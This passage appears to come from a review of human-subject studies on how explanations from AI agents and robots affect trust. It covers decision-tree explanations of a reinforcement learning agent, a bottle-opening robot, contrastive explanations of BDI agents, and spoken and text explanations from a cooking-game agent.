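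Decision trees also did well in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, which compared them with two kinds of text and with programs as explanations of a reinforcement learning agent. Participants found explanations in ordinary language significantly easier to use, but they predicted the agent's behaviour better with a tree. The researchers also varied whether participants' first video of the agent showed it succeeding or failing, which changed their first impression of the agent but not its ability.

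An explanation that people like can therefore be a worse guide to what the agent will do next. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds et al., 2019) reported a different mismatch with a robot that had learned from human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps. The robot combined a model of the forces involved with a grammar of the steps, such as gripping, pushing and twisting. Live displays of its internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary did. However, the parts of the system that produced the most trusted explanations were not necessarily those that contributed most to opening bottles.

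Edmonds and colleagues compared explanations of one robot, so we cannot tell from a higher trust rating whether trust was better calibrated. Their finding suggests that trust could be misplaced if it depends on a tidy display of the robot's steps. People might then trust a robot that knows the right steps but grips too weakly to open the bottle as much as one that opens it.

### Full, contrastive and missing explanations

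Explanations do not always raise trust. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared full explanations with contrastive ones, which explain why an agent took one action instead of another. BDI (belief, desire and intention) agents use explicit goals, conditions and preferences to choose among plans written in advance, so a program can read the reasons for an action directly from the plan.

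In one of the paper's examples, an agent that wants coffee fetches its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts, including that the agent prefers getting coffee from the kitchen to buying it and that Ann, a colleague with a better coffee machine, is not in her office. An explanation of why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing one has only two parts, that it had a card and that it preferred using its own.

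Winikoff showed people six decisions, three by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. After exclusions, 104 people remained. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones (p = 0.009 for the robot and p = 0.042 for the drone), but neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who saw no explanation. Median trust in the two systems was 3.33 and 3.5 out of five with no explanation, 3.5 and 3.67 with contrastive explanations, and 3.0 and 3.17 with full ones, although the paper is inconsistent about which full-explanation median belongs to which system.

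For two of the six decisions, people given full explanations were also less convinced than people given none that the system had done the right thing (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Winikoff suspects that long or complicated explanations can reduce trust. A full explanation also gives people more reasons to disagree with.

That could be good or bad depending on the agent's ability, which Winikoff did not vary. If the system was trustworthy, as he describes it, full explanations may have made people too doubtful. With a worse system, the same doubts might have been useful. He also excluded 27 people whose answers to the short and long trust questions disagreed, and it is hard to know how including them would have changed the comparison.

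Contrastive explanations could hide some mistakes because they are kept short by leaving out reasons that the chosen action and the alternative share, and by assuming that the agent's earlier steps were right. If the agent wrongly believed that Ann was out of her office, a colleague could spot the error from the full explanation but not from the one about the two cards. To find out whether this leads people to overtrust the agent, researchers would have to show them some decisions that the agent based on false beliefs.

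### A cook that announces its next task

In the missions, participants had time to read the robot's message before entering a building. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) studied explanations in Overcooked-AI, a faster-paced cooking game that researchers often use to test how well agents cooperate with people. In the agent's two-level policy, a manager network chose a task, such as putting an onion in a pot, and worker networks chose the movements to carry it out.

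This design makes honest explanations easy to produce, because the announced task is the one the policy has actually selected, unlike the Frogger rationales, which a separate network generated to sound like a player's reasons. But the manager could switch tasks at every time step, and a running commentary overwhelmed people in pilot tests. The researchers therefore limited messages to important moments, such as when the person was in the agent's way, and left at least six seconds between them.

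Thirty-eight people played four 80-second games with either no explanations, text explanations or spoken explanations. Players without explanations averaged 125 points and the others 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Players who heard explanations improved by 11.2 points per game, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who had none, but these differences were not significant either (p = 0.236). Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that their study was too small to detect effects of this size. Some players said they did not notice the text until later games.

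People who heard the messages tended to rate the agent as less trustworthy (p = 0.10). If a larger study confirms this, the likely reason is that the agent sometimes announced one task and then switched to another, a change that would be less noticeable in a silent partner. Lower trust might then be justified, since an agent that abandons tasks halfway is harder to work around. But everyone played with the same agent, so the study cannot show whether the messages help people tell a steady partner from an erratic one.
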